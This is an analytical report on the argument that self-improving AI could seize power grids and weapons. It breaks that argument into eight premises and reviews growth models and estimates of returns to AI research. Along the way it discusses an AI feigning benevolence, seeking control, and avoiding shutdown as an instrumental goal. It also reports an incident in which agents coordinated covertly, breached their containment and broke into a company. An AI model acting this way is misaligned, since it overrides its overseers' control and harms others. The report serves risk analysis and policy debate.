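# Self-improving AI and the seizure of critical infrastructure: the argument and its assumptions

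## The argument and its eight premises

A self-improving AI is one that does the research needed to build a more capable AI, which then does that research better. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have debated whether such a process could escape the control of the people who started it. In the most alarming version of the idea, a machine ends up controlling the systems a society depends on, including electricity, water, communications and even weapons.

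People who hold this view usually argue roughly as follows. Researchers will one day build an AI that does AI research as well as they do. It will build a better AI, which will build a better one still, until one of them can think better than people about nearly everything. That AI will have goals, and people will be in the way. It will take control of the power grid and the missiles because nobody will be able to stop it.

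Strong AI, also called human-level or general AI, is a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Some philosophers instead use the term for the idea, explained in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, that running the right program could give a machine consciousness and genuine understanding. The takeover argument is about what a machine can do, so it doesn't need to settle whether that idea is true. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI.

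"Intelligence explosion" has a less settled meaning. In older writing, it covers both the self-improvement loop and its result, a machine far more intelligent than humans. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it by speed alone, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This report uses the newer sense, so an intelligence explosion might end well short of superintelligence.

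### Where the argument comes from

Alan Turing raised this worry before anyone had described the mechanism. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his 1951 warning that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that even if people might keep it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the species would still be humbled.

The mechanism came from the British statistician I. J. Good, who observed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines. Vernor Vinge reproduced the passage in his essay on the *Technological Singularity*, which did much to introduce it to a later generation. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention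 anyone need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often omit this condition, and the extract in Gizmodo ends in an ellipsis just before it. Good did not write the paper as a warning. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and most of its section headings concern meaning, recall and assemblies of brain cells.

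The 1965 version describes a loop and its result but contains almost nothing about motives or power grids. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supplied the motive. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) argued that the danger is a machine's indifference to humans rather than resentment of them, because human survival requires scarce resources and a machine pursuing almost any goal could find other uses for them. They added that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was strong enough to stop. They also wrote that superintelligent AIs "with access to pervasive data networks and autonomous robotics" could harvest all available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, but they included that access in their description of the machines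 without arguing for it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its academic form. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he treated machines with general abilities far beyond human ones as a different kind of problem from ordinary automation. Such a machine's intellect, and the technologies it could develop, might make it "unstoppably powerful", so he concluded that its designers had to give it human-friendly motivations from the start. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider public. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) gave a reason besides self-improvement to expect a sudden shift from human to machine control. If computing power kept getting cheaper before anyone found the algorithms for general intelligence, whoever found them could then run a great many human-level AIs at once.

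By then, people had begun to rely on the phrase more than on the reasoning behind it. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* summarizes Yudkowsky and Bostrom's version, in which an AI that passes some threshold improves rapidly and its creators can no longer change its goals. It also complains that people often use "self-improving" as "magic words" that explain everything. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* opens with Skynet, the machine enemy in the *Terminator* films, then notes that a White House national security memorandum and the European Union's AI Act both treat the underlying mechanism as a serious concern.

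The argument returned to the centre of policy debate on 28 September 2026, when Chan and 21 co-authors published their paper. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural-network research, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They ask governments to find out how far AI companies have automated their own research, and to prepare ways of slowing it. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported the warning for Axios, along with its main qualification that an explosion is far from certain. Chan et al. describe loss of control in broad terms, up to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, and include no step in which a machine takes command of a power grid or an arsenal.

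### The eight premises

Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, reduces the argument to three steps: people will build such systems, the systems will compete with people for resources, and the systems will win. The essay reports finding little detailed writing on the third step. Writers often asserted it, pointing to self-replicating nanotechnology, recursive self-improvement or superhuman powers of persuasion. Dividing the argument into eight premises makes an unsupported step easier to notice.

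1. AI can do AI research as well as people. Writing code is only part of that research. Somebody also has to decide which ideas deserve an experiment, run it, and judge what the result means.

2. Improvements compound faster than they get harder to find. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed this as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Economists' models use a number, *r*, the returns to research: how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

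3. Chips, experiments and human work do not stop the loop. The premise matters most for a software intelligence explosion, one that better algorithms drive alone while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. A related term is self-sustaining acceleration, progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in such outside inputs.

4. One system, or one group of cooperating copies, gets far ahead of every other. Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world is a decisive strategic advantage.

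5. The system has aims that control would serve, and it acts on them. Control need not be the final aim. It can be an instrumental goal, something sought because it helps with almost any further aim, as money does for people. Resources are the usual example, and so is not being switched off.

6. Greater ability brings power over people and institutions. A machine that reasons better than any general still has to turn that reasoning into obedience, money, access or force.

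7. It can command infrastructure and weapons through channels it can reach. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger a society: power, water, communications, transport, finance and defence. Much of it runs on operational technology, the computers and controllers that work pumps, breakers and valves, as distinct from the office network down the corridor. For nuclear weapons the corresponding term is nuclear command and control, which covers the people, procedures and communications through which a state orders, authorises or withholds their use.

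8. It can hold what it takes. A takeover, in the sense used from here on, is an AI system gaining control over people and institutions that they cannot reverse. An afternoon's control of a dam does not qualify.

The eight premises belong to different fields. The first three are about research and its inputs, which economists can try to measure. The fourth compares one developer's machines with everyone else's, and the fifth is about what a trained system is disposed to do. The last three are about the world outside the laboratory, where the relevant experts are people who run substations or guard launch procedures. Few writers know all of these fields well, which may partly explain why some premises have received much more attention than others.

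### How to find an unstated assumption

An unstated assumption is a claim that a conclusion depends on but that the author neither states nor argues for. Logicians call an argument valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, and this definition gives a mechanical way to find unstated assumptions. The method is to look for a coherent story in which every stated premise is true and the conclusion is false. If there is such a story, the argument needs another premise to rule it out. The next step is to add the weakest premise that does so, then repeat the search.

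A popular version of the argument is "It would improve itself and take over the defence systems." Its stated premise is that the machine would improve itself, and the rest is the conclusion. In several possible scenarios, the machine improves itself but does not take over the defence systems.

- The machine makes itself somewhat better and then stalls, because the remaining improvements are too hard to find or because it runs out of chips to test them on. Premises 2 and 3 rule this out.
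- It becomes brilliant, but so do forty other systems, some of which guard the networks it would have to enter. Premise 4 deals with these.
- It becomes brilliant and spends its days proving theorems, since nothing in its aims calls for a missile. That story needs premise 5.
- It tries to take command, and the officers decline to obey it. Premise 6 is the missing piece.
- It can persuade or outwit anyone it talks to, yet the orders that matter travel through people and equipment it has no way to contact. Here the gap is premise 7.
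- It gets in, and by evening the technicians have pulled the cables and gone back to manual control. Only premise 8 excludes this.

The sentence already implies premise 1, since a machine that "would improve itself" must be able to do the research. The word "would" also implies that somebody builds the machine and that everybody leaves it running while it improves. These two assumptions are not numbered separately, but people's failure to intervene comes up under premises 3, 6 and 8, where human work, institutions or resistance could interrupt the sequence of events.

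The exercise moves the dispute from the conclusion, where people tend to trade intuitions about science fiction, to particular claims that somebody can check. It does not show whether the added sentences are true, and all of them may be.

A longer example lists its premises carefully but still leaves a gap. Around 2017 Patrick Sullivan, a lieutenant colonel then studying at the US Army War College, published an essay in War Room urging that AI become a permanent part of military strategy. He stated five premises: superintelligent AI is realistic; its developers will work without limits; they will be private companies outside the defence industry; their interests will differ from the state's; and the result will threaten human existence. The first premise contains the whole self-improvement loop, with an AI "bootstrapping its own code" until a superintelligence emerges. Sullivan gives the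 AI's motives as competition over resources and self-protection, which is premise 5 of the list above. He also tells readers to expect the machine to get past any physical or digital barrier, a strong form of premise 6.

From there the essay reaches "the worst machine war scenarios imagined in science fiction". None of the five premises explains how the machine would gain or keep command of a weapon. The omission is odder because Sullivan insists that the machine will arise in a private company's commercial product, and such a system starts out far removed from any launch procedure.

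Vincent Carchidi's *Should Strategists Worry About the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023) similarly identifies an "unspoken assumption" in many defence plans that engineers can reproduce biological intelligence in silicon. Planners expect this to produce new capabilities, which would then lead to force structures with fewer human soldiers. Carchidi draws on a philosophical argument that the assumption is false, but he does not claim to resolve the question.

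Much of the disagreement among AI researchers also starts at this level. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. The competing views come with different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data on automation may not settle the disagreement.

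### Three claims that people run together

It takes different premises to argue that AI progress may accelerate sharply, that an AI may escape control, and that an AI may seize infrastructure. These claims often appear in a single paragraph as though each followed from the one before.

Sharp acceleration depends on premises 1 to 3. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could prevent it. Diminishing returns bear on premise 2, and the other three bear on premise 3: limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as long training runs. Whether the resulting systems have dangerous aims and whether one company gets them first are separate questions.

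An AI escapes control when the people responsible for it can no longer correct it or shut it down. This requires some form of premise 5 and small-scale versions of premises 6, 7 and 8: the system must get past its particular overseers, find a way out of its environment, and stay out. It need not be superintelligent or ahead of its rivals. Chan and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, on cybersecurity tests that each was supposed to do in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board, reached the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents breached containment without an intelligence explosion, though they did not escape permanently. Chan and colleagues do think acceleration would make escape more likely, because as people do less of the research themselves, they may lose the chances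 and the expertise to notice problems. That link is causal, so someone can still accept the claim about escape without the claim about acceleration, or the reverse.

Seizing infrastructure requires premises 5 to 8 in full, plus premise 4 or a substitute, such as several rival systems that choose to act together. Premises 1 to 3 are not strictly necessary, because a machine might reach the required ability through ordinary progress led by human researchers. Nintil assumes no recursive self-improvement, advanced nanotechnology or superhuman manipulation, and argues that speed, memory and better planning are enough for plausible scenarios of harm. In the familiar argument, the self-improvement loop is supposed to create the gap in ability that premises 4 and 6 rely on. Showing that the loop would fail therefore rules out only one route to a takeover. Premises 4 to 8 would still need support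 even if the loop were shown to work.

Two other dangers superficially resemble seizure by an AI. The first is AI-enabled cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, which GovAI, the research institute where Chan works, includes among the risks in its summary of the September paper. Human attackers with a capable tool could black out a city without premise 5, since they supply the motive, and without premise 8, since they may only want to cause damage. Breaking a control system can also be much easier than operating it. The second danger is that a government or company uses a lead in AI to overturn the checks on its own power. That needs something like premises 4 and 6, but people again supply the aims, and the AI may do exactly as they ask.

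## The philosophical case for an intelligence explosion

People argued for premise 2, that improvements compound faster than they get harder to find, long before anyone had data on it. They relied mainly on three arguments, which differ mostly in how explicit their assumptions about growth are.

### From a better designer to a smarter machine

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including machine design, and he thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that the process would repeat. If people built the first such machine, it is within the range of what people can design. Because the machine is a better designer than people are, it can go beyond that range and build something more intelligent than itself. Its successor can do the same,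 and so on.

That reasoning leads to a series of machines, each smarter than its designer, but this is not enough for an explosion. Chalmers himself considered a case in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series is smarter than its designer, but the total gain stays within about 21% of the starting point.

Chalmers relied on what he called a proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever designers become more intelligent, their skill at designing intelligent systems increases in proportion. A 10% gain in intelligence then leads to another gain of at least 10%. He expected human-level AI within centuries, AI smarter than any human within decades after that, and superintelligence within decades more. By superintelligence he meant AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. All of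 this holds only if there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to build better ones, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of desire to do so.

The thesis fixes the size of each generation's improvement but not how long a generation takes. At 10% a generation, a thousandfold increase takes 73 generations, or about 17 months if each takes a week and 73 years if each takes a year. Chalmers treated speed separately. If computers doubled in speed with every two years of work by their designers, and the designers ran on those computers, successive doublings would take two years, then one year, then six months, and speed would pass every finite level within four years. He accepted that physical limits would stop the process short of infinity, but doubted that human thinking is anywhere near them.

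Chalmers's evidence for proportionality was thin. He argued that Alan Turing's design ability exceeded the average person's by a relatively small amount, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) objects that this example samples growth at a single, unusually favourable moment, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries in computing. He also objects that it conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing machines. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability alone, but it isn't obvious that Turing's computers could design anything. These objections leave the thesis unsupported but don't refute it. Chalmers seems not to have been very attached to it, since he thought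 denying it was perhaps the most promising way to resist his argument.

### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replaced generations with a rate. The speed at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance:

dI/dt = O / R

Optimisation power, O, is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance, R, is how much of that effort is needed to raise the system's intelligence, I, by one unit. These definitions make the equation true almost automatically. The substantive claims are about how O and R change as I increases.

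Suppose the system does its own research, so that O grows in proportion to I, and suppose R stays constant. Then dI/dt = kI, where k is a constant, and I grows exponentially, I = I₀eᵏᵗ, with a fixed doubling time. This growth can be fast or slow, depending on k. Thorstad points out that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold.

Now suppose R also falls as 1/I, so that improvement gets easier as the system gets smarter. Dividing by 1/I means multiplying by I, which gives dI/dt = kI². Rearranging and integrating gives 1/I₀ − 1/I = kt, and therefore

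I = I₀ / (1 − kI₀t)

When t reaches 1/(kI₀), the denominator is zero and intelligence is infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

In Bostrom's worked example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures fit the equation dI/dt = kI(c + I), where c is a constant human effort and the machine initially contributes as much as the humans do. If the machine contributes nothing, the same equation has intelligence doubling every 18 months instead of becoming infinite at 18 months.

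In the table below, optimisation power is always proportional to intelligence, and only recalcitrance varies. Every row starts at I = 1 with the same rate of improvement. One unit of time is how long intelligence would take to double at that initial rate.

| Recalcitrance | Equation | Type of growth | Time to reach I = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = I² | Hyperbolic | 1 |
| Constant | dI/dt = I | Exponential | 7 |
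| Rises as √I | dI/dt = √I | Quadratic | 61 |
| Rises as I | dI/dt = 1 | Linear | 999 |
| Rises as I² | dI/dt = 1/I | Slower than linear | About 500,000 |

An observer at the start could not tell these five worlds apart. Whether an explosion happens depends on the assumed form of recalcitrance, so the argument needs a reason to prefer the top row.

Even the top row depends on each improvement feeding back instantly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper published by the research organisation Forethought, treats the loop as a series of steps that each take time. If a trip round the loop always takes at least some minimum time, intelligence can't become infinite by any date, however large each improvement is. The equation with I² then gives doubly exponential growth, which is extremely fast but always finite. Intelligence can become infinite by some date only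 if the loop time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Revising the software around a model may take seconds, but designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Probably nobody in the field expects a literal infinity, so the result is mostly useful for showing that loop time is worth measuring.

### Does recalcitrance fall?

Bostrom based the 1/I assumption on history. He supposed that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he thought roughly matched Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) combined with better software. If constant effort produces exponential gains, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I.

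Thorstad replies that the research effort behind Moore's law was nowhere near constant. By one economic estimate, sustaining it took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He also denies that intelligence grows in proportion to the number of transistors. Transistor counts on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

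The second objection matters much more than the first. The economists measured effort per doubling, while Bostrom's recalcitrance is effort per unit. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, so the number of transistors gained each year grew more than a millionfold, while effort rose eighteenfold. Whether recalcitrance rose or fell depends on how intelligence relates to transistor count. If intelligence is proportional to transistor count, recalcitrance fell sharply, and Bostrom's model still predicts an explosion. If each doubling of transistors instead added a fixed amount of intelligence, the yearly gain stayed flat while effort grew, so recalcitrance rose.

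Bostrom also gave five specific reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Thorstad finds three of them plausible but insufficient: engineers could streamline the first computer emulation of a human brain, train a system on much more text, or run it on more hardware. Each might produce a burst of progress, but none gives a reason to expect the burst to continue through many orders of magnitude. The other two are that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, and that a system might become good enough at general reasoning to apply it to itself. Thorstad calls these restatements of the hope behind the hypothesis, because Bostrom offers no evidence that either will happen. That criticism seems fair for the software insight. The shift to general reasoning does describe a mechanism, though it leaves open whether the resulting improvements would be fast or slow.

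### Five reasons for doubt, and some replies

Thorstad's wider case is against growth that stays exponential or faster until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He begins by arguing that this is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. In a comment under *Summary*, a forum digest of his paper, one reader replied that the world economy has itself grown faster than exponentially over the long run, so it isn't extraordinary to expect more of the same. The reader granted, though, that explosive economic growth wouldn't by itself imply an explosion in intelligence. The economist Michael Kremer provided respectable evidence for the historical pattern in 1993, when he found that population growth rates over the last million years were roughly proportional to population size, which produces a hyperbola. But Thorstad uses the same history as a warning. A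 well-known hyperbolic model from 1960 predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026, and demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so that the easy ones are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would meet the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from whoever is working on it.

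The commenter accepts that discoveries get harder but denies that progress must slow down as a result. If each doubling of AI efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but also doubles the research that the same chips can do, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. If the research needed tripled each time instead, each doubling would take 50% longer than the last. Which case applies depends on the returns to research, which have to be measured. The commenter adds that orders of magnitude more intellectual labour would have most of the practical effects of an explosion, even if no single system became vastly smarter than a person. This is probably the best reply to Thorstad, but it shifts the subject somewhat, from smarter systems to more labour. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a labour explosion and notes that there is still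 no model of an actual intelligence explosion.

The third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. The fourth reason is physical. Transistors are only about ten atoms across, and a circuit can carry only so much power before it overheats. Both points show that growth must slow eventually, but they are weaker evidence that it would slow before machines were far more capable than people, which is the point in dispute.

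Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. But the chess and Go gains are measured in Elo points, which are logarithmic, so a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The chess and Go results therefore can't show that intelligence lags behind computing power without an argument that Elo is the right scale.

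### Can a system predict better by improving itself?

Sebastian Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, tried to avoid arguing about intelligence in general by looking for recalcitrance in one task. He chose prediction because so many other skills depend on it, including hacking and persuasion. His model of a predictor uses Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D)

The probability of a hypothesis given some data equals the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, times the prior probability of the hypothesis, divided by the overall probability of the data. A system can improve its predictions in four ways, and Benthall thinks each offers little to a system working on its own.

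- It can calculate more accurately, but no further than perfect accuracy.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with better priors, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without data.
- It can get more informative data, but for that it has to interact with the outside world, at a cost that depends on the world.

He concludes that a system could not improve very far by rewriting its own algorithms, and that it would need better hardware and data. This usefully identifies where the inputs come from, but it doesn't show that the room for improvement is small. Exact Bayesian calculation is impractical for most realistic problems, so a system that relies on rough approximations could be very far from optimal. A system that can buy chips or run experiments also isn't limited to rewriting its own algorithms.

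Benthall calls his argument "not decisive" and also makes a simpler one. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, as in the fourth row of the table, growth is linear and there is no explosion. He says Bostrom never mentions that recalcitrance might rise. That seems too strong, since Thorstad reports that Bostrom concedes improvements to brain emulations may soon meet diminishing returns.

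### Is intelligence one quantity?

All of these equations treat intelligence as a single number, which Chalmers said he was assuming for simplicity. Systems are hard to rank this way because each is better at some things and worse at others, and there is no agreed way to weigh the differences. Some researchers think intelligence is a matter of how efficiently a system learns, rather than what it can do.

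Even an agreed ranking wouldn't measure the gaps between ranks. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) observes that growth that looks exponential on one scale can look linear on another. This is awkward for the proportionality thesis, because "10% more intelligent" has no definite meaning without a reason to choose one scale. For example, a series of 10% gains on one scale becomes a series of equal additions on a logarithmic scale, where each addition is a smaller percentage than the last.

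Some conclusions still hold after a change of scale. If a quantity becomes infinite by a certain date, its logarithm does too, so taking logarithms can't create or remove that kind of explosion. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives an example where the choice of measure matters. If a system's average time between mistakes rises to infinity, its percentage of correct answers only reaches 100, so an apparent singularity could be just a perfect score on one type of task.

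The loop requires only the ability to do AI research. That ability is narrower than intelligence and easier to define, so the argument is clearer when it is about research ability alone. But this version of the argument doesn't establish that a machine would outthink people about nearly everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check automatically, and systems might keep improving at those while stalling where no such check exists. To get from runaway research ability to superintelligence, the argument needs the further premise that skill at AI research brings, or can produce, skill at most other things. This may well be true, since a good enough researcher might find ways to train the missing skills. The premise is easy to miss in Good's argument because he defines his machine as surpassing people at everything from the start.

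### A weaker hypothesis

Some of the disagreement is about how much growth the argument needs. In a thread under *Summary*, a reader asked why an explosion would have to last more than a few days. One reply was that accelerating growth that soon stops would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader answered that the break comes when people are no longer the smartest agents, regardless of how growth continues afterwards.

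*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could change AI capabilities enough to affect safety within a short time. Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author go further in *Rebooting the Singularity*, defending both a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to support.

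The weak version doesn't require hyperbolic growth or any other change in the shape of the growth curve. If AI made research ten times faster and nothing else changed, each year would bring a decade of progress, which is an intelligence explosion in the newer sense. But the weak version gives less support to the rest of the takeover argument because, as Thorstad points out, slower growth gives rivals more time to compete and everyone else more time to react. Anyone who gives up the extreme version therefore needs other support for the claims that one system would get far ahead and that its abilities would be enough to overpower everyone else.

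## When self-improvement sustains itself: models and estimates

Recalcitrance, in Bostrom's sense, is hard to measure because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. Economists instead model the efficiency of AI software, which researchers can track by how much computing a fixed task requires. In their models, premise 2 (that improvements compound faster than they get harder to find) depends on the returns to research, r. Several groups have tried to estimate r, and most of their ranges include both values that would let progress sustain itself and values that would not.

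### The Jones model

Most of this work adapts a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Leaving out a constant, its central equation is

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software and R is research effort (in Bostrom's equation, R was recalcitrance). The exponent λ is at most 1. It allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, so that doubling their number may less than double their output. The exponent β is greater than zero and represents ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives

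growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

If research effort stays the same, this rate falls as A rises. Jones thought technology had kept improving exponentially anyway because it supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. In suitable units, R can be replaced with A:

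growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is below 1, progress slows, and if r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which also passes 1 when λ = β but otherwise has different values.

Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes four months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 1.5 that is 0.79 times as long, so the doublings take 4 months, 3.2 months, 2.5 months and so on, and the infinite series ends after about 19 months. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so progress slows. The table extends the example to other values of r.

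| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Months to a 1,000-fold efficiency gain | Months until efficiency grows ten times as fast | Efficiency gain needed for that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 212 | Never | – |
| 1 | 1 | 40 | Never | – |
| 1.07 | 0.96 | 33 | 81 | 2 million billion |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 25 | 33 | 1 million |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 17 | 17 | 1,000 |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 14 | 13 | 130 |

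Even when progress fades, software can improve considerably, becoming about 14 times more efficient in the first two years at r = 0.7. Only r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ affects how long it takes. If λ were 0.5 instead of 1, the series at r = 1.5 would take about 37 months to end instead of 19.

### Software, chip design and chip production

The example covers only one of three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, and developers can immediately use the improved system to continue that work. In the chip design loop, AI designs better chips or better processes for making them. In the chip production loop, AI helps increase the number of chips made, for example by earning the money to pay for them.

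The software loop is the fastest because, as Chan and colleagues note, better hardware usually has to wait for manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. If the software loop can sustain itself without the other two, they only make an explosion more likely.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better AI can bring in revenue, which buys more chips, which make the AI better still. In principle, this loop could keep capabilities accelerating on its own, even if the software loop can't sustain itself. They think it already operates within individual companies, although outside investors still provide most of what AI developers spend.

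### Estimating the returns to research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the Jones model to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They concluded that once AI could do all AI research, software progress alone could plausibly get faster and faster.

Researchers cannot observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β, which gives the returns to research. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the equation implies that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The returns to research therefore equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

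*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the kind of data such a calculation uses. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the computing needed to train a model to a given level halved every 8.4 months, or about 1.4 times a year. OpenAI's staff has doubled about 1.2 times a year since late 2022. Dividing 1.4 by 1.2 gives an r of about 1.2.

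That number is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, which alone would put r anywhere between 0.7 and 2.2. The two growth rates also come from different periods, and counting staff leaves out the chips they use to run experiments.

Tadepalli also compares estimates by Eth and Davidson, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

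| Estimate | Area of software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but three of the five ranges extend well below it. Language models are the most relevant case and have the highest central value, but there is only one estimate for them.

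Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. They calculated that if r stayed at those levels after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

The worked example gives a similar result. At r = 1.5, efficiency grows ten times as fast after about 17 months. At r = 1.2, the same speed-up requires software to become a million times more efficient, and the calculation assumes that returns hold steady throughout. Nobody knows whether software can improve that much.

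Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, don't provide a new measurement of r. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity, so their paper doesn't commit OpenAI or Anthropic to its conclusions.

### Is the loop strong enough already?

These estimates of r indicate what would happen once AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They also reject Good's certainty that an explosion would follow, since even fully automated research can face diminishing returns.

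Some models represent self-improvement as a loop of causes and give each link an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities. For example, if 1% more efficiency made AI 0.5% more capable, and 1% more capability produced 0.5% more research effort, then a 1% gain in efficiency would lead to only 0.25% more research effort.

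In their model, AI progress accelerates by itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the returns to research, r;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when software becomes more efficient.

They set the first number at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They based the third on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. A regression of index scores on training compute implies that one more point takes roughly 15% more compute, and they assumed that a gain in software efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute.

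There is almost no direct evidence about how much each extra index point raises AI research productivity, so they calculated how large the gain would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. With returns of 1, a lasting 15% gain in research productivity eventually makes software about 15% more efficient, which is enough for one more index point. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so by this calculation Anthropic would have reached that threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

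They made a rough comparison with recent progress. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, engineers at Anthropic reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold of 15%. Reaching the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

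Even 9% is probably too high, because it relies on people's own judgements of how much AI helps them, which could easily be inflated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold, which would be only 2% to 4% per point. Research also needs chips as well as labour, so a fourfold gain in engineers' productivity would raise research productivity by less than that.

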